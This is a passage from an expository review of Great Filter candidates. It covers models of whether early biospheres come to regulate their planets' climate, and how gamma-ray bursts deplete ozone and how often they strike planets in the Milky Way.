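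In sequential selection, with or without memory, a planet never dies for good. Arthur and Nicholson mention a possible rule that a roll of 1 ends the game, but leave it out to keep the mechanisms separate. Adding it shows how much memory could matter to the Great Filter. Without memory, the chance of surviving each roll is always 5/6, so after 127 rolls fewer than one planet in 10 billion is left.

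With memory, life on a planet with several dice goes extinct only if all of them land on one. On half the planets, life goes extinct because a one comes up before the first six. Of the planets that get a second die, 11 in 12 get a third before they roll a pair of ones, and after that extinction is very unlikely. Life survives indefinitely on about 45% of planets.

The version with memory has its own bottleneck, with most extinctions coming early and the survivors nearly safe. For it to leave life on only one planet in 10 billion, extinction would have to be about 10 billion times as likely as the first improvement, unless several later stages were also very dangerous. Arthur and Nicholson warn that "real planets are not like dice", and nobody knows the corresponding odds for a young biosphere.

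Arthur and Nicholson had found a similar effect of memory in a more detailed model in *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023). In this model, species help or harm one another directly, and each also warms or cools the planet slightly. Occasionally, a new species causes the dominant community to collapse, and another community replaces it. The new community is as likely to make the temperature worse as better. But communities that improve the temperature have larger populations and are harder to disrupt, so they last longer. Over time, a growing share of the surviving planets have such a community. Arthur and Nicholson suggest that Lucky Gaia may describe young planets and Probable Gaia older ones.

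They also compared planets where life could affect the temperature with planets where it could not, using 1,000 runs for each setting. About the same share of biospheres survived on both. Life's influence mainly allowed large populations at background temperatures that would otherwise have supported only small ones. This counts against Chopra and Lineweaver's premise that life lasts only where it regulates the climate, although the model includes no runaway greenhouse, which would make regulation necessary for survival.

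An early start helped much more. About 27% of runs survived when the background was hot throughout, compared with 68% when it heated up gradually from a comfortable temperature. The gradual change gave life time to build communities that could cope with harsher conditions.

### Can a planet's regulation evolve?

The case for Probable Gaia would be stronger if natural selection favoured organisms that stabilise their planet. In his 1982 critique of the Gaia hypothesis, Dawkins objected that selection cannot work on whole planets, because they do not reproduce or compete. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle had made a related objection a year earlier, in a review quoted in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*. For natural selection to produce Gaia, organisms that help to maintain it would have to leave more offspring than those that do not. But a microbe that uses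 energy to improve the climate helps its rivals just as much as itself.

Supporters of the Gaia hypothesis replied that regulation could be a by-product of how organisms feed and grow, as it is in ExoGaia. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) describes another possibility, using a model of microbes in connected flasks. Communities that improve their own flask become denser and spread into neighbouring flasks, so selection can favour whole communities. This works only for conditions that differ from place to place. Carbon dioxide and methane mix through the whole atmosphere, so a community that controls them gains no local advantage. On a young planet in danger of overheating or freezing, regulation of these gases would have to arise mostly as a by-product of feeding and growth.

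Doolittle has since become much more sympathetic to Gaia. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, he still accepts that Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection as biologists usually define it, but he proposes widening the definition to include things that persist without reproducing. One of these could be the whole family of organisms descended from the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive. Early in Earth's history, this family may have had rivals that died out. It may have lasted because its shared chemistry made it good at recycling scarce nutrients and exchanging genes.

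Lineweaver and Chopra build on this idea in *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias*. When branches of the family tree die out, the last common ancestor of the surviving branches can become a later organism, with traits that helped its descendants outlast their competitors. Lineweaver and Chopra argue that if these traits also help life survive a planet-wide crisis, they count as adaptations of the whole biosphere.

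This gives the bottleneck's survivors a Darwinian history, but it does not show that competition between microbes tends to favour traits that steady a climate. A microbe can outcompete its rivals by poisoning them or by eating the gas that keeps the planet warm. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Margarida Hermida and Samir Okasha raise a further problem, which Donoghue and colleagues summarise. Any contest between early families of life took place before the planetary feedbacks existed, so it cannot explain how those feedbacks arose. Hermida and Okasha think that long habitability could be just a fortunate by-product of life.

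Nutrient cycles on a single planet might compete even if planets do not. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, simulated four species that recycle a nutrient by two routes. The by-products of one route slowly use up a chemical reserve in the environment. Once the reserve is gone, the climate changes abruptly and suppresses a species that the other route needs. The first route then takes over, although selection among individual organisms never favoured its genes over the other route's.

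The result depends on timing. When the climate ran ten times more slowly than the biology, one route displaced the other, but when it ran twenty times more slowly, both survived. The winning cycle was also no better for life as a whole, because the average amount of the nutrient fell. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that natural selection will often favour organisms that eventually destabilise the climate. They show that cycles can compete through their effects on a planet, but not that this competition makes the planet more habitable.

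Arthur and Wilkinson (2025), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, think Doolittle is solving the wrong problem. They argue that a theory of planetary regulation has to be consistent with natural selection but need not be derived from it, just as meteorologists do not derive the weather from quantum mechanics. They also complain that Doolittle says little about the environment and ignores decades of models in which regulation emerges among evolving organisms.

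The label "Darwinian" seems to matter little. For the Great Filter, the important question is how often regulation appears, and in the models it can appear without competition between planets. Dawkins's objection therefore does not make regulation rare, but it removes one reason to expect it, because selection will not reliably push a biosphere towards stability before the deadline.

### From the models to 10 billion planets

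Applied to a galaxy of 10 billion living planets, the survival rates in these models would leave a great many survivors.

| Model | Share that survives | Survivors among 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| ExoGaia, 10% of gases linked | At least 1% | At least 100 million |
| ExoGaia, 90% of gases linked | 77–88% | About 8 billion |
| Tyrrell's random planets | 1.45% | 145 million |
| *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, hot background throughout | About 27% | About 2.7 billion |
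| Dice with memory, where all ones means extinction | About 45% | About 4.5 billion |

A filter that worked alone would have to leave about one, so even the lowest rate in the table is about 100 million times too high.

These rates are not estimates for real planets, because each depends on parameter ranges that the modellers had to choose without data from other inhabited planets. Nicholson and colleagues say that nobody can translate ExoGaia's numbers into real-world values. They chose gases that trap heat on average so that many planets would become warm enough for life. The overall success rate in Tyrrell's model varied greatly among 37 alternative versions, although both luck and feedbacks decided the outcome in all of them.

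The models could also be too optimistic because of what they omit. In Tyrrell's model, life needs only a suitable temperature. If life needed six independent conditions to stay within limits, and each did so on 1.45% of planets, the expected number of planets in the galaxy where life survived would be about 0.09. Real conditions are unlikely to be independent, since temperature, rainfall and the composition of the air all affect one another, but the example shows how quickly extra requirements could reduce the number. Early impacts could reduce it too. Lenton notes that shocks are more likely to kill all life if they are concentrated in a planet's youth, when its biosphere is least stable.

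More computing would not settle how often life comes to regulate its planet. Even if all of Tyrrell's 10 million runs had failed, the true success rate could still have been 3 in 10 million, enough for 3,000 survivors. Trillions of runs could detect a rate of one in 10 billion, but they would only show more precisely what the model's assumptions imply.

The models are better evidence about which planets survive than about how many do. In both ExoGaia and Tyrrell's simulation, some planets are much safer than others because of their chemistry or feedbacks, and those planets account for a large share of the survivors. A bottleneck could empty the galaxy only if there were almost no such planets. Neither model gives any reason to think they are that rare, and they appear in Tyrrell's even though its feedbacks are drawn with no bias towards stability.

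Astronomers might eventually use the positions of inhabited planets to test whether life keeps planets habitable. Stars brighten with age, so the habitable zone moves outwards and its innermost planets become too hot. Lenton argues that if biospheres are usually short-lived, inhabited planets should be spread evenly across the zone. If life helps to keep planets habitable, more of them should lie near the inner edge, and some should lie too close to the star for a lifeless planet to stay habitable. That pattern would be good evidence that established biospheres regulate their climates. To work out how many biospheres died before they could do so, astronomers would also need to know how often life begins.

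## How a gamma-ray burst harms life on a planet

Gamma-ray bursts are the other candidate for a physical Great Filter. They do nearly all their lasting harm by destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Researchers disagree about how much ozone a burst destroys and how badly the loss harms organisms.

### What a burst is

Satellites built to detect nuclear explosions first recorded gamma-ray bursts in the late 1960s. Astronomers learned only in the 1990s that the sources lay in distant galaxies, and so had to be extraordinarily powerful. Several bursts a day occur in the observable universe, according to *Late Ordovician geographic patterns of extinction* (Melott and Thomas, 2008).

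Long bursts last more than about two seconds, and usually tens of seconds. *Radiation as a Constraint for Life in the Universe* (Abrevaya and Thomas, 2017) summarises the standard explanation for them, in which the core of a massive star collapses and drives a narrow jet of material out along the star's axis of rotation. Short bursts last about a second or less and come from mergers of very dense objects such as neutron stars. Astronomers confirmed this origin in 2017, when a short burst reached Earth about two seconds after gravitational waves from a neutron-star merger.

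Long gamma-ray bursts are the dangerous kind. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, find that short bursts are more frequent but too weak to threaten many planets. They also consider giant flares from magnetars, neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields, but a flare would have to occur within about 3 to 7 light years of a planet to do comparable damage.

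A burst harms only the planets in its beam. *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (Gowanlock, 2016) models the beam as two opposite cones, each spreading about 11 degrees from its axis. Together they cover a fiftieth of the sky, so about 49 in 50 bursts miss a given planet.

Because the energy is concentrated in this way, astronomers usually describe a burst by the power it would have if it shone equally in all directions. A typical value is 5 × 10⁴⁴ watts for ten seconds, or a total energy E of 5 × 10⁴⁵ joules. With Gowanlock's beam, the true output is a fiftieth of that, which is still about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 8 billion years. The fluence, the energy that arrives per square metre at a distance d, is

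F = E / (4πd²).

At 2 kpc, or about 6,500 light years, this comes to roughly 100 kilojoules per square metre (kJ/m²). Sunlight delivers that much energy to the top of Earth's atmosphere in about 75 seconds, so the burst would not noticeably heat the planet. It does damage because its energy arrives as gamma rays, which break molecules apart.

### From gamma rays to ultraviolet

The gamma rays never reach the ground because the atmosphere absorbs them. They deposit most of their energy about 33 km up, in the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. About 0.2% of the energy reaches the surface as a flash of ultraviolet light. In *Did a gamma-ray burst initiate the late Ordovician mass extinction?* (2004), Melott, Lieberman and colleagues estimate this flash at about five times the ultraviolet of a bright sunny day. It lasts seconds and reaches only the side of the planet facing the burst,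 so they expect it to do little harm if the burst is 2 kpc away.

The slower damage begins with nitrogen, which makes up most of Earth's air:

1. The gamma rays, and the electrons they knock loose, split nitrogen molecules into single atoms: N₂ → N + N.
2. Nitrogen atoms react with oxygen to form nitric oxide: N + O₂ → NO + O.
3. Nitric oxide destroys ozone: NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂.
4. The nitrogen dioxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide: NO₂ + O → NO + O₂.

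Together, the last two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The nitric oxide acts as a catalyst, because it comes out unchanged and can destroy more ozone. A single gamma-ray photon can produce thousands of nitrogen oxide molecules, and each can go through the cycle many times.

Ozone normally absorbs about 90% of the Sun's UVB, a band of ultraviolet that is especially harmful because DNA absorbs it strongly. Once the ozone thins, more UVB from the planet's own star reaches the surface and harms life there. The burst is over in seconds, but the nitrogen oxides stay in the stratosphere for years, until they sink into the lower atmosphere and rain out as nitric acid. The ozone takes about a decade to recover fully.

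The brightest gamma-ray burst yet recorded reached Earth in October 2022 from a galaxy about 2 billion light years away. It disturbed the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, and a satellite about 500 km up measured a change in the electric field there. Piran and Jimenez mention similar disturbances from a burst in 1983 and a magnetar flare in 2004. The 2022 burst delivered less than a thousandth of a joule per square metre, at least 100 million times less than 100 kJ/m², so it did not endanger the ozone layer.

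Nitrogen dioxide is also a brown gas that absorbs visible light. In *Climatic and Biogeochemical Effects of a Galactic Gamma-Ray Burst* (2005), Melott, Thomas and colleagues calculated that the gas would dim sunlight by up to a few percent, most strongly near the poles, and suggested that this might start an ice age. The nitric acid rain would be too dilute to do much harm. In the years after a burst, the rain would deposit roughly as much nitrate as lightning produces, and it might act as a mild fertiliser because most living things are short of usable nitrogen.

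### How much ozone a burst destroys

The standard figures come from two papers of 2005. The first, *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst* by Thomas, Jackman and colleagues, simulated a single burst. The second, *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth* by Thomas, Melott and colleagues, varied its strength, position and timing. (The physicist Brian Thomas, who led both, is not the Thomas who wrote about the anthropic shadow.)

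Both papers use a NASA atmospheric model that follows 65 chemical species across 18 bands of latitude, from the ground to about 116 km. Because the burst's chemical reactions take seconds and the recovery takes years, the researchers ran the model in two stages. The first covered a week in one-second steps, with the burst arriving on the fourth day. The second covered 20 years in one-day steps. They removed industrial chemicals such as CFCs from the model and measured the damage by comparing each run with an identical run without a burst.

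A burst of 100 kJ/m² reduced the planet's total ozone by 26% to 38% at the lowest point, depending on the season and the latitude beneath the burst. The worst-hit latitudes lost 55% to 74% of their ozone. Bursts over a pole caused the most severe local losses but left the other hemisphere almost untouched, because stratospheric winds blow mainly from the equator towards the poles. Spreading the same energy over 1,000 seconds instead of one made no significant difference.

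Ozone loss increases much more slowly than the strength of the burst. Ten times the fluence produces ten times the nitrogen oxides but only about twice the ozone loss, because less ozone is left to destroy, the nitrogen oxides increasingly react with other gases, and ultraviolet light penetrates deeper and creates new ozone lower down.

| Fluence | Distance of a typical burst | Average loss over the planet | Largest loss at any latitude | Loss at an altitude of 32 km |
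|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kJ/m² | 6.5 kpc | 16% | 28% | 64% |
| 100 kJ/m² | 2 kpc | 36% | 55% | 91% |
| 1,000 kJ/m² | 0.6 kpc | 65% | 80% | 98% |

The averages and the largest losses in the table are for a burst over the equator in March. Thomas and his co-authors doubt that their model handles the chemistry and heating correctly at 1,000 kJ/m², so the bottom row is only a rough guide.

### Which figures to use

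Later researchers have confused the columns of this table. Piran and Jimenez cite ozone losses of 68%, 91% and 98% for the three fluences and call them averages. Gowanlock gives the first figure as 64%, says all three are local maxima, and reports global averages of 16%, 36% and 65%.

The 2005 paper supports Gowanlock's averages. The larger figures are the losses at one altitude, 32 km, a month after the burst, not averages over the planet or the losses at the worst-hit latitudes. The paper uses them only to show that ozone loss has a limit. The 68% seems to be an error for 64%.

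The difference matters because the ultraviolet at the surface depends on all the ozone overhead. If a full ozone layer lets through a tenth of the UVB, a layer with a fraction x of that ozone lets through roughly 0.1 to the power x. This treats UVB as a single wavelength, but it agrees with Thomas and Jackman's estimate that losing half the ozone roughly triples the UVB. By the same formula, losing 36% multiplies the UVB by about 2.3, while losing 91% would multiply it by about 8.

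Piran and Jimenez take 100 kJ/m² as the fluence that threatens life, as other researchers have. Thomas and his co-authors chose this level because a typical burst would deliver it from 2 kpc, their cautious estimate of the probable distance of the nearest burst aimed at Earth in the last billion years. In 2011, Melott and Thomas assumed that an average ozone loss of 35% would cause a mass extinction. The model gives almost exactly that loss for 100 kJ/m², but they based their assumption on earlier modelling, so it is not an independent measurement of what life can withstand.

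After the correction, the threshold can therefore still serve as a rough guess at when a mass extinction becomes likely, but it is not evidence that a planet would lose nearly all its ozone, let alone all its life. Piran and Jimenez make a larger error at 1,000 kJ/m², which they say would "wipe out nearly the whole atmosphere". In the model, such a burst destroys about two-thirds of the ozone, which is only a trace gas. Gowanlock calls a planet within 2 kpc of a burst and inside its beam "sterilised", but concedes that "mass extinction" might be a better term.

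The threshold strongly affects how many planets are in danger. If a mass extinction required losing 65% of the ozone instead of 36%, the fluence would have to be ten times higher. A typical burst would then be lethal only out to about 0.6 kpc, and the area of the galaxy's disc within its range would be a tenth as large.

### What the extra ultraviolet does to organisms

In the 2005 simulations, DNA-damaging ultraviolet rose in places to as much as 16 times its normal global average. Experiments suggested that many marine microbes would die wherever it exceeded twice that average. The main concern was phytoplankton, the drifting microbes that feed most ocean life. If they died, the animals that depend on them would starve.

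Those calculations left out the scattering of light in the air. Thomas, Neale and Snyder (2015) included it in *Solar irradiance changes and photobiological effects at Earth's surface*. They simulated a burst of 100 kJ/m² over the South Pole in June, which reduced the global average ozone by up to 32%. They found that the earlier method had overestimated the UVB at the surface by up to a factor of about two. The estimated peak in DNA-damaging ultraviolet fell less, from about 15 times the normal global average to 11.

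Their more important result is that the harm varies between organisms. They weighted each wavelength by its measured effect on different organisms and processes. The radiation that stops Antarctic phytoplankton from taking up carbon rose to between two and five times its normal level, but the radiation that inhibits photosynthesis in one of the other plankton species they tested never reached twice its normal level. Oat seedlings also grew less well, so land plants would not be safe. For people, the ultraviolet index reached 29, and 11 or higher means extreme risk.

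The 2015 results also weaken the case for an ice age. The earlier papers counted the light that nitrogen dioxide absorbs but not the extra visible light that gets through when ozone is lost. With both included, sunlight dims by a few percent in most places for less than a year and then becomes slightly brighter than normal. The far south is the only place that gets much darker, and that lasts only a few months.

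In *Solar irradiance changes and phytoplankton productivity in Earth's ocean*, Neale and Thomas (2016) calculated how much the same burst would reduce photosynthesis in the sea. They used measurements of *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant phytoplankton of the open ocean. Productivity fell by at most 2–3% over the full depth that light reaches, and by 5–7% in the well-mixed layer near the surface.

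The effect is so small partly because UVB penetrates only the top few metres of the open ocean. These microbes are also more sensitive to longer ultraviolet wavelengths, and the brown haze blocks some of those. In deeper water, the haze reduces photosynthesis more than the extra ultraviolet does, because it absorbs the blue light the microbes depend on.

This is good evidence that the ocean's food supply wouldn't collapse immediately, but phytoplankton could still suffer serious harm. Neale and Thomas point out that microbes near the surface could suffer enough DNA damage to stop growing while they were still photosynthesising. Their model also omits polar species, which repair themselves more slowly, and damage that builds up over months. *Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts in Earth's Biosphere* (2009) had concluded that such models needed more biological data to reach "even moderate accuracy".

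All these estimates assume an oxygen-rich atmosphere. A planet with little oxygen has no ozone layer for a burst to destroy, and anything living on its surface already tolerates strong ultraviolet radiation. Earth has probably had a substantial ozone layer for only about the last billion years.

### The dispute over cosmic rays

Bursts might also produce cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, travelling at nearly the speed of light. When cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, they create showers of other particles, including muons, which resemble heavy electrons and can penetrate the ground and the sea. A strong enough stream of cosmic rays could destroy ozone as well, and harm organisms that water or rock would protect from ultraviolet light.

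Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts*, a 2005 preprint that takes into account a jet of cosmic rays, suggests that a burst can affect life as far as 150 kpc away. That is five times the width of the Milky Way, so a burst anywhere in the galaxy could harm every planet in its beam.

Most other researchers leave cosmic rays out. Piran and Jimenez argue that the galaxy's magnetic field would scatter the great majority. A proton of 100 billion electronvolts travels only about 1 kpc before the field deflects it. The scattered cosmic rays would also reach planets outside the beam, but they would be spread out and much weaker. Particles with more than about ten million times that proton's energy could travel almost straight and arrive with the gamma rays, but nobody has shown that bursts produce them in large numbers.

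If they did, they should also produce neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything. Melott, Lieberman and their co-authors noted in 2004 that nobody had detected any from a burst. Searches using the IceCube detector in Antarctica have since covered more than a thousand bursts without convincingly linking neutrinos to any of them. This makes a huge output of cosmic rays less likely, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one, and 150 kpc now looks far too high.

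### Did a burst cause the Late Ordovician extinction?

A gamma-ray burst may have caused a mass extinction on Earth. Melott, Lieberman and their co-authors propose the Late Ordovician extinction, about 443 million years ago, as the most likely case. It was among the largest of the five great mass extinctions and came in two pulses, between half a million and two million years apart. They call the idea a "credible working hypothesis" and accept that changes in climate also contributed.

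Their main evidence is which animals died out. Trilobites, which were armoured sea animals, were about 1.5 times as likely to die out if their larvae drifted in open water as if their larvae lived on the sea floor. Species in shallow water fared worse than those in deep water, and clams on the surface of the sea bed fared worse than those that burrowed. This pattern fits a surge of ultraviolet light, which water and mud would block. Some drifting animals also seem to have died out before the climate cooled, which would mean cooling did not kill them.

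But other causes could also explain this pattern. The sea level fell as ice sheets grew, which would have destroyed shallow habitats, and drifting animals are sensitive to the temperature and chemistry of surface water. The hypothesis was attractive in 2004 partly because the haze from a burst might explain why an ice age began during a warm period, but the 2015 calculations make that much less likely.

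Melott and Thomas tested the idea by simulating bursts over different southern latitudes and comparing the damage with the extinction rates on three ancient continents. Thomas and his colleagues had suggested in 2005 that extinction should be worst near the equator, but the continent nearest the equator had the lowest rate. Only a burst almost directly over the South Pole fitted the data, because it would do the most harm at middle latitudes.

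The test was weak because there were only three data points, and the researchers could choose the latitude of the burst to fit them. The extinction rates also covered a longer period than the first pulse. To fit the data, the burst would have to be over a point south of 75° S, a region that covers only about 1.7% of Earth's surface. If the result is right, places that were north of the equator at the time, including parts of what is now northern China, should have largely escaped the first pulse, which is a prediction geologists can check.

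Direct evidence of a past burst may be impossible to find. Gamma rays leave no crater or layer of unusual metal, and the nitrate they produce dissolves in water. Melott and Thomas expect no radioactive traces to have lasted until now, unless a strong burst of cosmic rays accompanied the gamma rays.

Physical evidence supports the rival explanations. Ice sheets on the southern continent of Gondwana left deposits, and rock chemistry shows cooling and a shortage of oxygen in the sea. Geologists have usually attributed the first pulse to cooling and falling seas, and the second to warming and a loss of oxygen. In 2020, David Bond and Stephen Grasby argued that volcanic eruptions caused both pulses by warming the climate and depriving the sea of oxygen. Volcanism could also explain deaths that came before the ice. Geologists still disagree about how these causes fit together, but none of the causes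 requires a gamma-ray burst, and the burst hypothesis remains a minority view.

Even if a gamma-ray burst caused the Late Ordovician mass extinction, complex life survived it. Trilobites, molluscs, corals and early fish all came through, so animals did not have to evolve again from single-celled organisms.

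## How many planets gamma-ray bursts have reached

Astronomers have seen thousands of long gamma-ray bursts, all of them in other galaxies, so they have to scale down from these to estimate how often one strikes a planet in the Milky Way. Piran and Jimenez made this estimate for lethal bursts, those delivering at least 100 kJ/m².

### From distant galaxies to one planet

Long bursts differ enormously in power. Piran and Jimenez describe the variation with a luminosity function, a formula for how many bursts occur at each luminosity L:

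φ(L) = n₀ × (L/L*)^(−1.2) when L is below L*

φ(L) = n₀ × (L/L*)^(−2.4) when L is above L*

Here L* is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ watts, and n₀ sets the overall rate. Bursts become about 1.6 times as common with each tenfold drop in luminosity below L*, and about 25 times rarer with each tenfold rise above it.

Ignoring beaming introduces little error into the formula. Beaming reduces the number of planets each burst hits, but astronomers undercount bursts by the same factor because they see only those aimed at Earth.

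Piran and Jimenez estimate a burst's energy by assuming that it lasts 20 seconds at half its peak luminosity. A burst at L* then releases about 3 × 10⁴⁶ joules (3 × 10⁵³ ergs). By the inverse-square law, it delivers a fluence of 100 kJ/m² at about 5 kpc. The typical burst in the ozone studies had about a sixth of that energy and was lethal out to 2 kpc.

The fraction of the galaxy's stars within lethal range of a planet is p. Piran and Jimenez assume that bursts occur where the stars are, in a disc that thins out exponentially from the centre. In that disc, about 1% of the galaxy's stars lie within 2 kpc of Earth, and about 9% within 5 kpc. Most of the danger comes from bursts with luminosities around L*, because faint bursts are common but have a short lethal range, while the brightest can reach most of the galaxy but are very rare.

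The expected number of lethal bursts in a time t, for a planet at distance R from the galactic centre, is

N = t × V × f × ∫ φ(L) p(L, R) dL,

with L measured in units of L*. V is the volume of space that contains one galaxy like ours on average, and it converts a rate per volume into a rate per galaxy. Piran and Jimenez set it at a ten-millionth of a cubic gigaparsec, which is a cube 3.26 billion light years on a side.

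The factor f corrects for the Milky Way's metallicity. Metallicity is the share of a star or galaxy made up of elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals. Long bursts mostly occur in small galaxies with low metallicity. Piran and Jimenez compared the metallicities of the Milky Way's stars with those of galaxies that have hosted bursts, and found the two distributions overlap by only 5–10%. They therefore set f at 0.1, which cuts the expected number of bursts to a tenth.

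With the central value of every input, the integral gives roughly 0.45 lethal bursts per billion years at Earth's distance from the centre.

### The odds for Earth

Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Piran and Jimenez repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different values. They report these chances that at least one long burst has reached Earth with a given fluence:

| Fluence | In the last 0.5 billion years | In the last 1 billion years | In the last 5 billion years |
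|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kJ/m² | 95% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 100 kJ/m² | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 1,000 kJ/m² | 4% | 7% | 25% |

The chance of a short burst delivering 100 kJ/m² is only 14% even over 5 billion years.

The middle row does not fit a single constant rate. If the rate were constant and Earth had a 50% chance of being hit in half a billion years, its chance of escaping would halve every half billion years. The chance of a hit would then be 75% over a billion years and 99.9% over 5 billion.

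Averaging over uncertain rates can explain most of the difference. If the true rate is high, a lethal burst has probably struck Earth within the past half billion years, but if it is low, Earth may well have gone much longer without one. Suppose the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two lethal bursts per billion years, so that higher rates are progressively less likely. The chance of no lethal burst in t billion years is then 1/(1 + 2t). This makes the chance of at least one 50% over half a billion years, 67% over one billion and 91% over five billion, close to the published figures.

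That range of rates is very wide, perhaps too wide. The central rate of 0.45 per billion years would give chances of about 20%, 36% and 90%, so the published 50% depends heavily on the possibility of much higher rates. Piran and Jimenez list n₀ as 0.15, with uncertainties of +0.7 and −0.8, which would allow a negative number of bursts. The rate comes from earlier work by David Wanderman and Piran, which Gowanlock quotes as 1.3 bursts per cubic gigaparsec per year, with uncertainties of +0.6 and −0.7. In the same proportions, the uncertainties on 0.15 would be about +0.07 and −0.08, a tenth of those listed. If the larger uncertainties are not just a misprint and the simulations used them, Earth's chance of a hit in the last half billion years is well below 50% on these assumptions.

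### Danger zones in the Milky Way

Stars are more crowded towards the centre of the galaxy, so in this model the danger is greater there. In the body of their paper, Piran and Jimenez put the chance of a lethal burst within a billion years above 95% out to 2 kpc from the centre, but in the abstract they extend this to 4 kpc. The discrepancy is large because, in their model of the disc, about a quarter of the stars lie within 2 kpc of the centre and more than half lie within 4 kpc. In both places, they put the risk below 50% only beyond 10 kpc.

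The share of all the galaxy's planets that bursts reach is a more useful figure for the Great Filter. Piran and Jimenez estimate that within a billion years, 90% of planets receive at least 10 kJ/m², 40% receive at least 100 kJ/m² and 5% receive at least 1,000 kJ/m². The lethal threshold is 100 kJ/m², so by this estimate 60% of planets avoid a lethal dose in that time.

They give no derivation for the 40%, and it is hard to reconcile with their odds for particular places. About 90% of the stars on their disc are closer to the centre than Earth is, and planets there should face at least Earth's 60% risk, so lethal bursts should hit more than half of all planets. If the risk falls evenly from 95% at 2 kpc to 60% at Earth's distance, the share hit is a little over 80%.

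### Do metals keep bursts away?

The tenfold reduction for metallicity is the most disputed step. In *Protecting Life in the Milky Way* (2006), Stanek, Gnedin and colleagues argued that the reduction should be much larger. The five nearest long bursts then known had all occurred in faint galaxies with between a tenth and a half of the Sun's share of oxygen. Less than a quarter of present star formation happens in galaxies with so little oxygen. If metals made no difference, the chance that all five bursts would occur in such galaxies would be about (1/4)⁵, or 0.1%. A fuller simulation gave nearly the same result.

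There is also a physical reason to expect the pattern. A long burst needs a stellar core that is still spinning rapidly when it collapses. Metals, especially iron, make a star's gas more opaque, so the star's light pushes more of the gas away in a wind, and the wind carries off much of the star's spin. Stanek and colleagues concluded that the Milky Way was already too rich in metals for long bursts by the time Earth formed. The one burst in their sample from a fairly metal-rich galaxy had less than a ten-thousandth of the energy of a typical distant burst.

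In a comment on an early version of their paper, Melott objected that the galaxy's average metallicity hides a lot of variation. The Milky Way keeps absorbing small, metal-poor galaxies, perhaps one every few hundred million years, and their gas could form the kind of massive star that produces gamma-ray bursts. Its central bulge contains stars only about 200 million years old that have fewer metals than their older neighbours. Galaxies that host bursts also show signs of recent mergers unusually often.

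Melott also cited a source of very energetic gamma rays that some astronomers had interpreted as the remains of a burst in our galaxy within the last few tens of thousands of years. In 2012, the H.E.S.S. telescope team identified that source as a nebula powered by a pulsar, so it no longer supports his case. The argument from mergers is still good. Five bursts were enough to show a strong preference for metal-poor surroundings but too few to establish an absolute limit. Later surveys, which Spinelli and colleagues cite, found that most host galaxies have less than about 70% of the Sun's metallicity, a much looser limit than the 15% that Stanek and colleagues tentatively suggested for powerful bursts.

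Li and Zhang (2015), in *Can life survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the high-redshift universe?*, corrected for metallicity in the opposite direction. They assumed that bursts come from stars with less than 40% of the Sun's metallicity. By their figures, such stars make up about 4.6% of the Milky Way and 2.7% of the nearby universe as a whole, so they raised the rate by a factor of 1.7. They then multiplied it by 0.27 because the Milky Way forms few new stars for its size. Together, the two corrections roughly halve the rate, whereas Piran and Jimenez cut it tenfold. Li and Zhang expect 0.93 lethal bursts at Earth in 500 million years.

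### Gowanlock's two galaxies

Metallicity affects where bursts occur as well as how many there are. Piran and Jimenez lowered the rate for the whole galaxy but still placed bursts where stars are densest. Gowanlock compared two possibilities in a three-dimensional model of the Milky Way that grows from the inside out. The model gives each star a birth date, fires bursts in random directions and records when a star lies within 2 kpc of a burst and inside its beam. It includes all the bursts but only 1% of the stars, to save computing time.

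In both versions of the model, a gamma-ray burst currently occurs somewhere in the galaxy about every 860,000 years. In the first version, the burst rate depends only on the rate of star formation. In the second, it also depends on metallicity. A region's tendency to produce bursts is greatest below 40% of the Sun's metallicity and falls to zero at about 130%.

| | Bursts follow star formation | Bursts also need few metals |
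|---|---|---|
| Stars spared at 8 kpc over 1 billion years | 65% | 90% |
| Stars spared at 8 kpc over 5 billion years | 30% | 30% |
| Spared stars per square parsec at 2.5 kpc, over 1 billion years | 128 | 400 |
| Spared stars per square parsec at 8 kpc, over 1 billion years | 36 | 50 |

According to Gowanlock's summary of the results, at least about 65% of stars survive a billion years without a lethal burst, but this figure applies only at Earth's distance from the galactic centre.

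The two versions differ much more closer to the galactic centre. In the second, the inner galaxy has become so rich in metals that it has produced no bursts in the last billion years, and all 400 stars per square parsec at 2.5 kpc are spared. In the first, only 128 are spared, or about a third. Even so, stars are so densely packed near the centre that the inner galaxy has more than three times as many spared stars per unit area as Earth's neighbourhood. An individual planet in the first version is more likely to escape at 8 kpc, but most of the planets that escape are in the inner galaxy.

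Gowanlock suggests that his estimate of the risk at Earth's distance from the galactic centre may be lower because he modelled the disc in three dimensions and estimated the burst rate differently. He also gave every burst the same lethal range of 2 kpc, whereas Piran and Jimenez included brighter bursts that kill from much farther away. In the first version, his fixed range probably makes the inner galaxy look somewhat safer than it is.

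### The safest place has moved

In *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way* (2020), Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues combined a full range of burst luminosities with a galaxy whose metallicity varies with time and location. They also counted supernovae and short bursts that would deliver 100 kJ/m².

For the last 500 million years, they find about 1.3 lethal events at Earth's distance from the galactic centre, nearly all of them long bursts. Planets between 2 and 8 kpc from the centre were the safest, with one or fewer. Within about 1.5 kpc there were more than two, mainly supernovae and short bursts. The outer galaxy, where Piran and Jimenez thought life was safest, had two to five long bursts, because stars are still forming there from gas with few metals.

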